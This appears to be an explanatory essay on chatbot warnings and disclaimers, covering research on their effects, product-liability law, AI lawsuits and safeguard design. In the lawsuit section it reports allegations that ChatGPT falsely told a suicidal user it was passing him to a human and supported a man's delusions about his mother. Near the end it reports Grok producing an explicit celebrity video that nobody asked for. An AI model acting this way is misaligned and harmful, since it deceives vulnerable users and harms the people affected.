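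In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media and technology researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot may not help them and could even harm them (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). Campos-Castillo explains the argument further in an interview with Higley (2026, *Ask the expert*).

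Studies show that people who feel close to chatbots already know the chatbots aren't human and become attached anyway. If the attachment doesn't depend on believing the chatbot is human, a reminder that it isn't won't weaken it. Reminders might even strengthen the attachment by encouraging people to confide in the chatbot. People often do so because they believe a machine won't judge them, tease them or turn their school against them, and decades of research show that confiding in someone increases closeness.

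Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also fear that reminders will hurt users. People can take comfort from a chatbot and also be sad that it is artificial, which researchers have called a bittersweet paradox. A reminder might deepen that sadness for someone with nobody else to talk to. They warn that, in the worst case, it could encourage suicidal thoughts, because a user might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot. One young person who died by suicide expressed such a wish in a final message.

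There is better evidence that reminders may be useless than that they do harm. Ibrahim and colleagues' study of the banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" is close to a randomised test of a reminder. The banner didn't change how much participants trusted the chatbot, how understood they felt or whether they would use it again. But participants had one short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas someone using a companion chatbot may have talked to it for months.

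The evidence of harm comes mostly from users' own reports. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), one user says that remembering the bot is "entirely fictitious" when in a low mood deepens their loneliness. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about confiding in an AI because they had no one else. Both users had these painful thoughts without prompting. A banner might bring such thoughts on more often, or it might add nothing to what they already feel. Similarly, the young person's final message shows a wish to reach the chatbot, but it doesn't show that a reminder caused that wish.

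There is also some evidence that reminders could help. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to talk to the companion chatbot Replika or play games for 21 days. Replika had no overall effect on their social lives, but people who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships with others. If seeing the chatbot as humanlike causes those effects, a reminder that changed this perception might help. However, the study did not assign people to see Replika as humanlike, so it can't show that this perception was the cause. People also treat software like a person even when they know what it is.

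Leaving lonely users without reminders may not be safe either. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with few social ties who seek emotional support from AI companions have lower well-being, though this may be because unhappy people are more likely to seek such support. Whether people become dependent on chatbots is also less settled than the reminder rules imply. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that found meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but not enough evidence to call them true attachment or a behavioural addiction.

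Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on the wording and timing of reminders, including when to pause them, rather than their abolition. They suspect the risk is greatest for users who come to the chatbot because they feel alone. A three-hour timer doesn't account for that, and would interrupt a chat about recipes and a conversation about grief in the same way.

### The disappearing medical disclaimer

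A reminder that a chatbot isn't a doctor is more practical, because it is relevant to whether a user should act on an answer. These disclaimers have become much rarer. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models.

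The starting figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. Across all the models, only 4.8% of answers about emergencies had one. Even when disclaimers were common, they were often missing where a wrong answer could quickly cause harm.

Sharma and colleagues also tested models on 1,500 medical images and report that the share of responses with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their other results, because Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of only four models from that year, gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type.

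The study counted an answer as containing a disclaimer only if the model stated that it was not a medical professional or could not replace one, so "I suggest you consult your physician" did not count. It also tested the models through the interfaces that programmers use, so it would have missed any notice a company prints in its app's chat window. The fall is real, but it applies only to explicit disclaimers inside the answers.

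More recent figures show why the definition matters. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about mental health. About 85% advised seeing a professional, while 11% included a disclaimer about the model's own limits. Disclaimers were more common in answers to patients and relatives (14%) than in answers to clinicians (6%). These percentages can't be compared directly with the 0.97%, because the study covered only mental health and used an AI model to classify the answers. They do suggest that models now mostly give advice on what to do next instead of disclaimers. By Wogalter and colleagues' standard, that is an improvement, because the advice gives an instruction. But people may stop heeding it if nearly every answer ends with it.

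Sharma and colleagues could not find out why the disclaimers disappeared. On images, the more accurate models used fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64), so developers may have felt less need for them. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who studies how people use AI, told O'Donnell in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* that removing disclaimers is one way companies might win users' trust as they compete for customers.

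### Do "can make mistakes" notices make people check?

Losing a disclaimer matters only if the disclaimer had an effect. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed the evidence in June 2026, focusing on chatbots that organisations provide, such as an airline's service chatbot or an employer's help tool. They separate three things a warning might change: whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it and whether they rely on it. Someone can doubt an answer and still use it, or check it and miss the error.

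Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings about errors are among the easiest measures for organisations to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. All 18 studies in their main comparison examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. None of the three trials that tested a general warning recorded whether people checked anything.

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports the most direct trial. In it, 186 medical students were given three cases that could each fit two diagnoses. After choosing one diagnosis, students received feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in favor of the other. Half the students saw a prominent warning familiar to ChatGPT's users, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

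This result doesn't rule out that the notice helps some people. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the effect could be large in either direction. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight that people usually give advice in such experiments, which left little trust for the warning to reduce. Someone who believes whatever a chatbot tells them might react differently. Warned students may have thought harder, since 60% of those who kept their diagnosis explained why they disagreed, compared with 51% without the warning, but the difference could be due to chance.

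In a larger trial that Blanchard and colleagues summarise, Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people AI advice on logic problems and on estimating quantities from images. A permanent disclaimer made people rely less on wrong advice in some versions of the task. But it generally did not help them tell good advice from bad, and some groups grew more confident after making poor decisions.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If a general warning makes a user reject one answer in ten, regardless of quality, she avoids two wrong answers but also rejects eight right ones. A study that counted only the wrong answers she accepted would find that the warning worked.

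A 2025 experiment led by Spearing, also in the review, found the same pattern as Ibrahim and colleagues. Telling people why AI is an unreliable source lowered their general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of a particular piece of AI-generated misinformation. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a small exploratory study, raises the possibility that a disclaimer backfires because people read it as a sign of honesty.

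Most people probably don't need to be told that chatbots make mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults for Google and the Ad Council, which runs public information campaigns. Seventy per cent thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking its output, 75% said they did so at least some of the time.

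People may overstate how much they check a chatbot's answers. About 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, but a chatbot's errors often look as plausible as its correct answers. Others had stopped checking because the tool had usually been right, or because checking defeated the purpose of using a quick tool.

Respondents also liked reminders to double-check results in sample notices, and disliked statements that AI makes mistakes. Kelley and colleagues therefore advise companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings and to tell people how to check. This fits the research on trigger warnings, where warnings without instructions did little. But people's preferences are a poor guide to what protects them, since these respondents also liked being told that AI is "constantly improving".

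Checking facts also can't correct every failure. In a trial by Bean and colleagues that the review describes, 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The AI models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did no better than people using whatever they would normally use at home. Much of the problem was in how people and the models communicated, and a warning about the model's mistakes doesn't help someone who left out a symptom or misread a good answer.

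Notices that point to a specific weakness look more promising. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told users where an AI system tended to fail, and in three kinds of task this helped them catch errors and rely on the system more appropriately. A link to a source makes an answer easier to check, and in a separate experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources. Adding an explanation, which can make an answer seem complete, made them rely more on both right and wrong answers.

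## Whether warnings mainly shift responsibility to the user

Many chatbots carry a general notice that they can make mistakes, although trials have found little sign that such notices help people tell good answers from bad. Critics say the notices are there to protect the company. Their argument has four steps:

1. Companies know that warnings change little about what people do.
2. A warning weakens the legal claim of someone who gets hurt.
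3. A warning costs less than a safer product.
4. Companies therefore adopt warnings for their own benefit, not their users'.

Some lawyers think OpenAI's terms of use mainly shift responsibility to the user. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, one interviewee said the company meant to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as it could. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who co-heads an AI practice, called the new terms "just a shift in liability" and said nobody knew whether they would be enough. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice and that its behaviour had not changed. This doesn't really answer the critics, because it means OpenAI changed the terms but not the product.

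### What companies know

Some warnings clearly change what people do. Google's redesigned browser warning page led most people who saw it to turn back, and deterrence messages cut the share of men who tried to enter a fake pornography site by a third to a half. The claim that warnings change little is much more accurate for trigger warnings, sensitive-content screens and general notices about chatbot errors.

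It is harder to establish that companies know this, though the research is public and a company can also run its own, as Google did with its browser warnings. OpenAI is defending a lawsuit over the death by suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If OpenAI can count those messages, it could also study what users did after receiving them.

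But people who could find out whether warnings work may still not know. Sevincer and colleagues surveyed German students, and nearly half expected a warning to keep them away from upsetting material, which the experiments mostly contradict. A product manager could easily make the same mistake in good faith.

### How a warning affects a lawsuit

In the United States, someone hurt by a product can usually make two warning-related claims against its maker, and the maker can respond that the person knew of the danger.

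| Legal idea | What it means | What a warning does |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn | The seller did not tell users of a danger it knew or should have known of | Defeats the claim, if the warning was adequate |
| Design defect | A reasonable alternative design would have made the product safer, and without it the product is not reasonably safe | Depends on the state, as courts disagree about how much it counts |
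| Assumption of risk (a defence) | The injured person knew of the danger and chose to face it | Helps the seller prove that the person knew |

The definition of a design defect comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a 1998 summary of product-liability law that American courts often follow but don't have to. A course outline from NYU Law (2014) reproduces the wording.

Suppose the person whose chatbot convinced them to euthanise their dog sues the company. They could argue that the company never told them its veterinary advice was unreliable, which is a failure to warn. They could also argue that the chatbot should have refused to recommend euthanasia until a vet had seen the dog, which is a design defect. The company would point to the notice under every answer that the chatbot can make mistakes, and argue that the owner knowingly took the risk.

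Evidence that warnings change little helps companies defend against failure-to-warn claims, because the injured person normally has to show that a proper warning would have made a difference. Many American courts presume that the person would have heeded an adequate warning, which leaves the company to show otherwise. But a company that argues people ignore warnings will struggle to claim that the warnings it does display keep anyone safe.

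### Why the legal rule decides which safeguard is cheapest

A warning costs a company almost nothing to add, while a safer product takes engineering work and may put some customers off. The company's choice also depends on who pays when somebody gets hurt. Suppose a fault in a chatbot would cost its users $1 million in total. A $5,000 warning would prevent 5% of those losses, and a $300,000 redesign would prevent 80%.

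| Company's choice | Losses to users | Company's bill if it must compensate them | Company's bill if a warning defeats their claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Warning | $950,000 | $955,000 | $5,000 |
| Redesign | $200,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

If the company must compensate its users, the redesign is its cheapest option. If a warning defeats users' claims, the warning is by far the cheapest option for the company, and users bear $950,000 of losses. The company could choose the warning simply by comparing its own costs, without being cynical.

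The comparison assumes that a safer design exists and that the warning is cheap, and neither is always true. Nobody can yet build a language model that never makes a factual error. A warning screen can drive visitors away from a platform, and large picture warnings may reduce cigarette sales. The claim that warnings are cheaper than safer products is strongest for small, general notices, which hardly anyone acts on.

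### How pack labels protected cigarette makers

Cigarettes show how a required warning label can protect a manufacturer from liability. Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey woman, smoked for about 40 years. She and her husband sued Liggett and two other cigarette makers in 1983, and she died of lung cancer the next year.

By then Congress had required a warning on every pack for nearly two decades. According to Quimbee's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc*, the 1965 labelling law also barred states from requiring any other "statement relating to smoking and health" on packs or in advertising. In 1969 Congress replaced that clause with a broader one, which barred any state "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" in the advertising or promotion of properly labelled cigarettes. The Cipollones' lawsuit raised the question of whether a jury's damages award counted as such a requirement.

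The case went to trial in 1988. According to a case note in the Tulane Law Review, *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc*, the jury found that Liggett had failed to warn of the risks before 1966, and that this had helped to cause Mrs Cipollone's smoking and death. But the jury also decided that she had knowingly faced a danger and was 80% responsible, so under New Jersey law she could recover nothing on that claim. Her husband won $400,000 because Liggett had made untrue promises about its cigarettes in its advertising.

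In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court considered claim by claim whether federal labelling laws blocked lawsuits against cigarette companies. The 1965 law blocked no lawsuits for damages. The 1969 law blocked claims that the companies' later advertising or promotion should have carried more or clearer warnings, and claims that their advertising had played down the warnings on the packs. It did not block claims that the companies had broken an express promise, lied about material facts, conspired to hide the dangers, or been careless in their testing and research. Three justices would have let every claim proceed, and two would have blocked more of them.

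The label therefore shifted some responsibility to smokers. They could no longer sue on the grounds that the companies' advertising should have warned them more clearly, but they could still sue over lies. The companies' protection came from the clause forbidding states to require more, not from the warning itself. If Congress ever requires a warning on chatbots, the wording of any such clause will matter at least as much as the wording of the warning.

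### A warning is no substitute for a safer design

American courts used to give warnings more weight. Under the 1965 Restatement, a seller could assume that people would read and heed a warning, and a product that was safe if they did was not defective. That rule puts companies in the last column of the table above.

The 1998 Restatement rejects the idea that a warning can always shift responsibility to the user. *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article on warnings and dangerous designs, quotes the Restatement's comment that "Warnings are not, however, a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design." If a company can reasonably design a risk out of a product, it must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. If it can't, an adequate warning will normally be enough. *Do Warnings Make a Product Safe?*, published by In Compliance Magazine, explains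 that design comes first because people do not always follow warnings. Experiments support that reasoning.

FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* describes one of the first cases to apply the newer rule. A man fitted a tyre to a slightly larger rim despite having seen a prominent warning against it, illustrated with a person thrown into the air. The tyre exploded and left him with permanent brain damage. His lawyer argued that other manufacturers already used a safer design, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the tyre maker.

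An injured person who ignored a warning can still lose their case. In a standard textbook quoted by *In Compliance Magazine*, the law professor David Owen writes that ignoring a warning should ordinarily bar compensation if the danger was evident and the person's disobedience was a substantial cause of the injury, provided the manufacturer had no simple way to design the danger out.

AI cases therefore also depend largely on whether a safer version was feasible. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, predicts that these lawsuits will succeed or fail on evidence of feasible alternative designs. A company can more plausibly say that it can't eliminate factual errors than that its chatbot can't end a conversation or alert someone when a child talks about suicide. Plaintiffs allege that companies had such features and either did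 not use them or withdrew them for business reasons.

### The European rule

The EU's new Product Liability Directive follows the same principle. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), it covers products that first go on sale or into use after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product in the text published by the Council of the European Union. According to one of the directive's recitals, which guide courts in reading the binding articles, warnings "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe", and a company can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Under the articles, courts must consider a product's labelling and instructions along with its design, its foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users.

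Contract terms can't exclude this liability either, so a chatbot's "at your sole risk" clause would not block a claim under the directive. A court may still reduce compensation if the injured person was negligent, and a company could argue that ignoring a clear warning was negligent. But foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as lapses of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children.

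The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will cover only death, injury, property damage, loss of data and medically recognised damage to mental health. A woman shown in a fabricated sexual video could claim under the directive for diagnosed depression, but not for humiliation alone. The directive also does not treat information, such as e-books and media files, as a product. Companies will probably argue that a chatbot's bad advice is information, while injured people will probably argue that it is a software fault.

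A chatbot that was on sale before the cut-off date stays under the older rules unless its maker substantially modifies it. An update, or the system's own continued learning, can count as a substantial modification if it increases the risk in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee. Companies update their chatbots often, so few popular ones are likely to stay under the older rules for long.

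### Disclaimers in AI lawsuits

Disclaimers helped OpenAI win *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. Fred Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host, as accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation. Goldman explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the judge found that a reasonable user like Riehl, who had seen repeated disclaimers and knew that ChatGPT made things up, would not have taken the answer as fact without checking. The judge also noted, in a passage that AEI quotes, that ChatGPT had told Riehl it couldn't open the link he gave it.

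A disclaimer weakened Walters's claim even though it was shown to the user, Riehl, and not to him. That makes sense in defamation law, because a falsehood that no reader believes does not hurt anyone's reputation, and Riehl saw through the answer within about 90 minutes. The same reasoning would be weaker for an ordinary user. In Kıyak and colleagues' small trial, a "can make mistakes" notice made no detectable difference to how often medical students followed ChatGPT's advice. A court that treats such a notice as proof that readers were sceptical is assuming something that researchers have not shown.

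The ruling is also a weak precedent. Walters also lost because he could not show that OpenAI was at fault and admitted that he had suffered no damage. Goldman warns that if disclaimers alone can defeat defamation claims, lawsuits of this kind are pointless. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, notes that the court relied heavily on what this journalist knew and did not set a general test for a "reasonable AI user".

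A customer did better in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, but it linked to a page with the correct rule, which did not allow this. Air Canada argued that he could have found the rule on that page. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible because he had no reason to double-check one part of its website against another, and ordered it to pay him about C$800.

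The leading case on physical harm is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, a companion chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a message above his chats reminded him that everything the characters said was made up. In 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the lawsuit go ahead. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, the judge dismissed only a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, so the claims over design and missing warnings survived.

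Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* summarises the central holding that the app is a product to the extent that the defect lies in its design, not in the ideas or expressions within it. A missing age check would count as a design defect, but it is less clear whether a character's declaration of love would. The ruling decided only whether the case could continue, and the parties settled before a jury could consider whether the reminder was an adequate warning. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court documents did not disclose the terms of this or several similar settlements.

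The Raine case comes closest to the critics' description. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that OpenAI cited its limit on liability and terms telling users they rely on ChatGPT "at your sole risk". The company also argued that Adam Raine had broken its rules, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. According to Carrier Management (2025), the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told reporters that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

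In its defence, OpenAI pointed to its terms of use and to ChatGPT's messages telling the boy to seek help. The terms could hardly have protected him in a crisis, because they gave him nothing to do at the moment of danger. The messages were at least an attempt to protect him, but if ChatGPT sent more than 100 of them and the conversations went on, the company had good reason to suspect that they were not enough.

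In another lawsuit, the parents of Zane Shamblin, who also died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT falsely told him it was handing the conversation over to a human, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). If that is right, the message was worse than a useless warning, because it could have led him to expect help that was not coming.

Disclaimers do the least for people who never used the product. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two lawsuits over a man who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The suits allege that ChatGPT supported his delusions about her. Adams's estate is suing too, and nobody can argue that she accepted the risk by agreeing to his terms of use. OpenAI has other defences. In lawsuits over a shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what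 the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also argues that ChatGPT is not a product.

Courts will have many chances to rule on these questions. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that lawyers expected the number of such lawsuits in California's coordinated proceeding to double to at least 50.

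In October 2026, eight American states also sued OpenAI. Their main accusation is that the company made unfounded claims, particularly to parents, that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). This resembles the claims about lies that survived in *Cipollone*. A notice that a chatbot makes mistakes is a poor answer to that accusation, and may even help the states by showing that the company knew about the errors while calling the product reliable.

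### Notices the law requires

A notice that the law requires is not evidence of a company's motives. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, makes operators tell users that they are not talking to a human. Operators must do this at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues, but they need not give the opening notice more than once a day. They must also have a procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

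California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers similar ground with more detail about children.

| Duty on the operator | Who it protects |
|---|---|
| Say that the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human | All users |
| Have and publish a procedure for preventing suicide and self-harm content, with referrals to crisis services | All users |
| Remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Users the operator knows are minors |
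| Take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and urging sexual conduct | Users the operator knows are minors |
| Disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Minors and parents |

The duty to remind users that a chatbot is not human is probably the least useful of these, since a banner with that message had no detectable effect in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. The duties on self-harm and sexual content require a company to control what the chatbot does, so they can protect a child who ignores every notice.

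SB 243 also avoids the problem in *Cipollone*. It gives injured people a right to sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and its duties add to those under other laws. A company that shows every required reminder can therefore still face a lawsuit over the chatbot's design. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, but this will only measure how often the message appeared, not whether anyone got help.

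### Lawsuits against compelled warnings

Companies sometimes go to court to avoid displaying a warning, which is some evidence against the theory that warnings mainly serve companies. In the United States they rely on the First Amendment, whose protection of free speech limits what a government can make a company say. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case, a state can fairly easily require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells, as long as the requirement is not unduly burdensome. Courts apply a much stricter test to other compelled statements.

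Courts have applied this to several warnings that resemble proposals for AI:

- In 2019 a federal appeals court blocked San Francisco's health warning on advertisements for sugary drinks, because the warning had to fill 20% of the advertisement and the city had not shown that it needed to be so large.
- In 2024 another appeals court blocked Texas from requiring pornography sites to display warnings about addiction and harm to the brain, finding the claims too contested. It let the state's age checks stand.
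- In November 2025 a federal judge in Colorado blocked a law that would have made social media companies show children notices about the effects of using social media.
- Picture warnings on cigarettes have gone both ways. An appeals court struck down one set in 2012, and another upheld a newer set in 2024 as factual and uncontroversial, though a dispute over the regulator's powers then held up the rule.

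A reminder that a chatbot is software should pass this test easily, since nobody disputes it. A notice that companion chatbots damage mental health would be much more vulnerable, because researchers still disagree about it. The warnings that lawmakers can most safely require therefore tend to be short, bland facts, which the evidence suggests do the least. Large warnings that name a harm are more likely to change behaviour but less likely to survive in court. Laws that regulate chatbots' behaviour also face constitutional objections. Character Technologies claimed First Amendment protection in *Garcia*, but the judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a language model's output is speech, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* notes with disapproval.

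### When a warning serves both sides

A warning may protect people even if a company adds it purely out of fear of being sued. A restaurant that lists allergens on its menu because of its lawyers still keeps a customer with a nut allergy out of hospital. Failure-to-warn law is supposed to work this way, with the threat of damages giving even a selfish company a reason to warn its users. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that courts have awarded punitive damages where a company knew of a danger and did not warn its users.

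The same pressure also produces useless warnings. The lawyers Twerski and Henderson, who drafted the 1998 Restatement, criticise failure-to-warn law for letting claims reach a jury on rhetoric alone. After an accident, it is easy to say that one more sentence of warning would have prevented it. A company that fears such claims has a reason to add the sentence whether or not anyone will read it, and users get more notices to ignore.

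Some people also want warnings for reasons other than changing behaviour. Ausness (2014), in *Danger Is My Business*, argues that personal autonomy and consumer choice can sometimes outweigh safety, since people have a right to take risks and buy dangerous products. If an adult understands that a companion chatbot flatters its users and enjoys it anyway, others should respect that choice. But this argument applies only to people who understand the risk and have a real alternative. It does not cover children or people who are harmed without using the product.

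The critics' claim that warnings mainly shift responsibility to the user holds up fairly well for general notices that give no instructions, appear on every answer or only in the terms of use, and are later used as a defence when somebody gets hurt. It doesn't hold for all warnings. An allergen list names the hazard and the dish, so the customer can order something else, whereas "ChatGPT can make mistakes" doesn't identify which answer is wrong.

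### Signs that separate protection from defence

Outsiders can rarely see why a company chose a warning, but they can see how it behaves afterwards.

| What to look at | Suggests protection | Suggests defence |
|---|---|---|
| What the company measures | Distress, false beliefs, bad decisions | How many people saw or accepted the notice |
| What it publishes | Results, including disappointing ones | Assurances that its research supports the notice |
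| What it does if the notice fails | Changes the default, meaning what happens to a user who does nothing | Keeps the notice as it is |
| Where the notice appears | At the moment of risk, with a step to take | In the terms of use, or under every answer alike |
| What its advertising promises | The same limits as the notice | Reliability that the notice disclaims |

Google does well on several of these. It measured how many people heeded its browser warning, redesigned it and reported the results, including disappointing ones. It was also open about what the data in its study of search warnings could not show. Google benefits from these warnings because they protect its reputation, but users can also see how the warnings benefit them.

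A company's failure to publish studies of its warnings is weak evidence that it added them mainly to shift responsibility. Publishing a study that shows a warning failed gives evidence to people who sue the company, so even a conscientious company may keep quiet. Lawmakers could remove that excuse by requiring every company to report outcomes, which would go further than the referral counts required by SB 243. A company's arguments in court are also weak evidence of its motives, because defence lawyers will use any notice that exists, including one its designers sincerely meant to help.

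Changing a default is the hardest evidence of concern for users to fake, because the company has to give something up. Someone who wants to know why a platform blurs self-harm posts can check whether it still recommends them to people who never searched for them. For a flattering chatbot, they can check whether the company made it less flattering after learning that the banner had not changed users' minds.

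## Choosing and testing a safeguard for a generative AI product

A social media platform usually deals with content after somebody has made and posted it. An image generator or chatbot makes the content itself, so the company behind it can step in earlier. It can build the product to refuse a request, produce something safer than the user asked for, or ask a question before producing anything. Once the content exists, the company has only the same options as a platform.

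### Five safeguards, from refusal to label

The table starts with the safeguards that depend least on what the user notices and decides.

| Safeguard | Example | Who it can protect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No undressed version of a photograph of a real woman | The person depicted, and strangers whom a dangerous answer would put at risk | Blocks some legitimate requests |
| Change the output | A question about whether a vet has seen the dog, then advice that depends on the reply | The chatbot user | The safer answer may be less useful |
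| Hide by default | A cover over a graphic wound | The viewer who would be upset | Most people look |
| Interrupt | A page before the user can share a realistic fake | A viewer or user who has something better to do than continue | People learn to click through |
| Label | "Made with AI" under a picture | The viewer who would be deceived | Easy to miss or misread |

Hiding content ranks above interrupting users only if it is the default, because a setting that people have to find for themselves leaves most of them unprotected. BIT, a British behavioural research organisation, studied settings that let people choose to see less sensitive content on social media. Only 26% of people said they used them, while 27% of adults said they had recently come across potentially harmful content.

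Safeguards higher in the table aren't always better. A chatbot that refused every question about chest pain would leave frightened people without help. A designer can start with refusal and move down the table when a safeguard's drawbacks for users outweigh the harm it prevents, as long as the next one can still reach the person at risk. A woman depicted in a sexual fake never sees the cover, the interstitial or the label, so protecting her requires a safeguard near the top of the table.

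When the chatbot user is the person at risk, changing the output is often the best choice. For example, the chatbot can ask a question that brings out a symptom the user forgot to mention.

### Where a screen fails and where it is defensible

Suppose an image generator makes a sexual fake of a real woman, blurs it and adds a warning. The person who asked for it will lift the blur, save the file and send it on. Because the blur exists only inside the company's app, the copies will be unblurred. Even a blur that stayed on the file would barely help. If ten people received the image and each independently had an 85% chance of uncovering it, the chance that none of them did would be about six in a billion (0.15¹⁰).

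When a user uploads a photograph and asks the product to undress the person in it, the company also has a sign that the person is real. Meta said it had no such sign for the woman in the clip that the Oversight Board ordered it to remove. Asking the user whether the person in the photograph consented would add little, because the user can lie and that person isn't there to answer.

Instructions for making a weapon also put strangers at risk. A warning page might turn away nine readers in ten, but those nine are probably just curious, and the tenth still gets the full instructions. The company therefore has to refuse the request. The chatbot should answer other questions about dangerous things, such as which cleaning products not to mix. It can name the products and explain what to do after an accident without describing how to produce more toxic gas.

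A screen is easier to justify for lawful graphic material that the user asked for, such as a realistic burn for a nursing student. The picture shows no real person, and the student knows roughly what to expect. The screen gives her time to turn her phone away from a child in the next seat. But it won't prevent much distress, because people who request a picture nearly always want to see it.

Covering a generated picture is more useful when the picture is more graphic than the request implied. Someone who asks for a scene from the First World War may not expect a dismembered soldier. The product can cover the picture, describe it briefly and offer a less graphic version. A platform showing someone else's photograph can't offer a less graphic version of it.

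### What chatbots and image generators do now

ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes, but OpenAI uses stronger measures for sexual content. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude immediately block the kind of requests that produce sexualised fakes, according to *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI has also been introducing a feature since January 2026 that predicts users' ages and switches on extra protections.

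In March 2026, OpenAI shelved a planned "adult mode" for erotic conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to opposition inside and around the company, while OpenAI's spokesperson said other work had higher priority. The company held the feature back instead of releasing it behind a warning.

In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added a "spicy" mode for sexualised content to the image tool of its chatbot, Grok. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, quotes the warning that came with it: "Please do not generate or spread content that violates local laws and morals." BBC News' *Elon Musk's AI accused of making explicit AI Taylor Swift videos* describes a journalist's test in which Grok asked for her date of birth but made no other age check. She selected "spicy", and the tool produced a video of Taylor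 Swift tearing off her dress, although the journalist hadn't asked for nudity. Other testers got similar results, though some videos came back blurred or with a "video moderated" message.

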